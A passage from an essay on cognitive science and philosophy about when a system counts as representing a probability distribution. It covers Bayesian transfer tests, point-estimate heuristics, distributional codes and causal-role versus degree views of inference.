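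Some familiar Bayesian abilities don't count as evidence under this test. To combine a cue with a prior, or with another cue, a system needs to find the posterior's peak, which it can also do by minimising a sum of penalties. Sato and Kording found in 2014 that people immediately reweighted a familiar cue when it came with a newly learned prior. Lippl and colleagues don't regard this as probabilistic transfer, because the prior and the cue were both Gaussian and the best answer was the posterior's peak. By the same reasoning, the scores of the people who looked for a coin in a pond measure how well they recombine what they have learned, but not whether they use probabilities to do it.

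Lippl and colleagues think a 2008 study by Whiteley and Sahani comes closer. People judged which of two images was shifted further to one side, with different rewards for the two answers. They chose almost optimally without immediate feedback that could have taught them the best response to each pair.

The test also implies that a probabilistic representation is useful. An animal with a posterior can learn a new task at a few levels of uncertainty and work out the rest, whereas an animal with a rule of thumb has to relearn the task at every level. People seem to learn some uncertain tasks faster than simple networks. Orhan and Ma found that their networks could reproduce how a monkey learned to sort stimuli into two arbitrary categories, but that six human subjects consistently did better than the networks. Orhan and Ma acknowledge that the people may just have had experience of similar tasks.

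How a system stores a posterior affects which tasks are easy. With samples, it can easily average any function by applying it to each sample and taking the mean of the results. Another proposal, the distributed distributional code, stores the averages of a fixed set of functions. A coin machine using this code might store the averages of θ, θ² and θ³, which after seven heads in ten flips are 0.667, 0.462 and 0.330. The chance of two heads in two flips is the stored average of θ², and the chance of exactly one head is 2 × (0.667 − 0.462), or 0.41. Any other question whose answer is a weighted sum of these averages is just as easy. The probability that the coin favours heads is not such a sum, so the machine could only approximate it, and would need many more stored averages to do so well.

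### A heuristic that passes and a reasoner that fails

Schütt, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Point Estimate Observers*, describe a method that has a prior and a likelihood but never averages. For example, a coin comes from one of two equally likely mints and lands heads. Half of the first mint's coins land heads with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.7. For the second mint, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. To infer the mint, a Bayesian averages each mint's two probabilities, getting 0.65 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the posterior probability of the first mint is 0.59. Schütt and colleagues' method considers only the most probable coin from each mint. These coins score 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so it chooses the second mint.

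Finding a maximum usually takes much less computation than averaging, especially with many unknown quantities. In human data from five tasks, Schütt and colleagues' method described people's choices better than a full Bayesian model in two tasks, equally well in two, and decisively worse in one. Two models based on sampling also improved on the Bayesian model, though in a different set of tasks.

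A system of this type could pass many tests of Bayesian transfer, because it stores its prior and likelihood separately and can use a new combination of them at once. It would get the braking distance wrong, because it would square its best estimate of the speed and answer 400 instead of 425. But people's answers vary, so a finite experiment could easily miss a difference of 6% and fail to distinguish the two methods.

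A system can also fail the tests while doing everything a Bayesian would do within its one task. Suppose someone seals the grid machine in a box with no way to enter a prior, a cost or a witness's report. It still multiplies each weight by a likelihood and averages the forecasts, but it cannot transfer anything to a new task. Yet sealing the box does not seem to have stopped it from making inferences about the coin. This objection only partly applies to Lippl and colleagues, because they wanted a testable definition and accept that it excludes some representations. One example is a posterior whose width never changes, which no experiment of their kind could distinguish from a single estimate to which later steps add a fixed margin of error.

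They also give an example of the opposite failure, in which designers build a distribution into a system that has little need for one. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a probability distribution and reconstructs the input from samples of that distribution. The distribution is designed to approximate a posterior, but in practice it may only prevent overfitting, which other methods can do about as well. Lippl and colleagues conclude that such a distribution is arguably not a probabilistic representation.

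### Causal role and degree

These cases favour a causal-role view of inference, on which a state is a posterior because of what produces it and what it produces. The sealed grid machine's weights qualify because likelihoods change them and they determine its forecasts in the right way. The autoencoder's distribution may not qualify, even though one can print it as a list of probabilities. The number of tasks a system can do doesn't matter, so a narrow device can reason about the one thing it deals with.

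It is hard to say how much of the causal role a system must fill. For Lippl and colleagues, a system marginalises if it approximates the mapping from a distribution to an average, even if it doesn't add up terms. The counting machine meets that standard, because its fraction takes the two numbers that fix the posterior and returns the exact average of θ. It lacks generality, though, because it can average θ but not θ², and only under one prior. A defender of the causal-role view could require the machine to consider the possible biases one by one, but this would also exclude anything that calculates with Gaussian curves by formula, including the Kalman filter.

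The rival view is that inference comes in degrees. A system does more inference if it can perform more operations on a state, follows the laws of probability more closely, and does so in a wider range of conditions. Lippl and colleagues say that both of their criteria come in degrees. On this view, the counting machine does very little inference, the grid machine does more, and a grid machine that could also take a loss function as input and simulate future flips would do more still. The human results are easier to describe this way, because people who transfer well between two familiar levels of noise but badly beyond them don't fit a simple yes or no.

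But the operations don't provide a scale for measuring degrees. The record machine can remove a discredited report and the grid machine can't, but the grid machine can take in a new kind of report without a new formula. Which machine ranks higher depends on which ability matters more for our purposes. A scale based only on the range of tasks would also rank the sealed grid machine no higher than the table machine, since each produces only one forecast. To explain why the grid machine seems closer to inference, we have to look at how it produces the forecast, which brings back the causal role.

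The answer may also differ between parts of a system. In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel ask whether the brain represents uncertainty at every stage of perception or only where it makes decisions, in a form that depends on the task. If the brain represents uncertainty only at the decision stage, a person may reason about the consequences of an error even though earlier stages of vision pass on only single estimates.
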